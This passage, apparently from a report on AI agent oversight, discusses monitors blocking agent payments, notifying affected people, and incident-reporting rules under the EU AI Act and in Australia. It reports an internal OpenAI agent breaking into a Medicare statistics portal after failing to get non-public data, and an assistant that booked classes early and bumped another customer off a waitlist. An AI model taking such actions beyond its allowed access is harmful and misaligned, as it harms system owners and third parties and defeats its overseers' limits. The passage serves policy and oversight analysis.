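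Current security standards count this as a success, even though the user has lost the deposit, has no apartment and is looking at an error message. A person facing the same demand could have negotiated, complained to the agency's manager, or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy, but the monitor did not give the user these options.

No compensating action can recover the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that the system should roll back a reversible step but leave the decision to the user when the step is irreversible. Before it aborts, it should explain the trade-off and let the user choose which loss to accept.

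One objection to asking the user is that the demand may be an attack. An attacker who wants bank records would want the system to ask the user to reconsider while a deposit is at stake and time is short. Another is that the question adds to the prompts that people approve without reading. And in some cases the user doesn't have the authority to accept the loss. A manager can't choose to pay a firm under government sanctions because the company would otherwise lose a deposit.

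These objections limit the proposal more than they refute it. The system can hold the documents while it asks the user, so asking only causes a delay. It can also warn the user that the request looks abnormal, and it can withhold the choice when a rule protects someone else. Bhatia and Neuman offer an argument but no experiment, so we don't yet know how well users would choose.

The purchasing company could face the same situation if its agent has paid a $500 deposit on a machine and the supplier will keep the deposit unless the $4,800 balance arrives by noon. No manager has approved the balance, so under a strict version of the rule the monitor blocks the payment. The block is correct, but if nobody hears about it until the afternoon, the company will have lost $500 on a machine it may have wanted. A request at 10:00 would let a manager choose between approving the balance and giving up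 the deposit.

### Telling the people affected

Some of the people affected by an agent's actions never used it. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym allowed (ASD, 2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The user might have been pleased, but the other customer could complain or ask for the place back only if somebody explained what had happened.

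A much larger case began on 19 June 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following months from documents that the government released to parliament:

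| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

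The violation went undetected for the first 54 days, a delay that a faster monitor could have prevented. The agent broke the rule as soon as it entered the portal, and the evidence was in OpenAI's records, among billions of other runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew about the violation.

The email then went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. A company that must notify someone should therefore agree on a contact in advance and treat the duty as unmet until that contact confirms receipt.

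OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records or of deleted data, but the agent had read program files and created a test file on the server. OpenAI could report this, but only the agency could check its own machines for anything else, and for 83 days it had no reason to look. Unlike a late refund, which still returns the same money, a late notice cannot restore the time the agency could have spent checking.

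The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the access and for its response. In October its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI should have alerted the government sooner, and outlined changes including immediate incident reporting (Dynamic Business, *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*).

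Australia's government has since announced mandatory reporting of AI breaches and a new regulator (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). The reporting duty doesn't exist yet. The government has accepted recommendations that officials consider reporting deadlines, but the recommendations set no rule or start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). Legislation is planned for 2027.

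### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A reviewer who can stop the system but approves nearly everything may still not provide effective oversight.

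Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authorities. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report.

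The 15-day limit starts when a firm becomes aware of the violation, so the rule still works when a violation is discovered late, but the limit never starts for a firm that never reviews its logs. If such a limit had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, it would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email.

Under the original Act, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. A company can find the date that binds it in the amended text. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

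Paying suppliers is not one of the listed high-risk uses, so Articles 14 and 73 would not normally cover the purchasing agent. The company's duties to notify its auditor and the supplier come mainly from its contracts, its policies and ordinary accounting rules. If those give no deadline for the notice, the company should set one and have the monitor track it, as it does for the approval.
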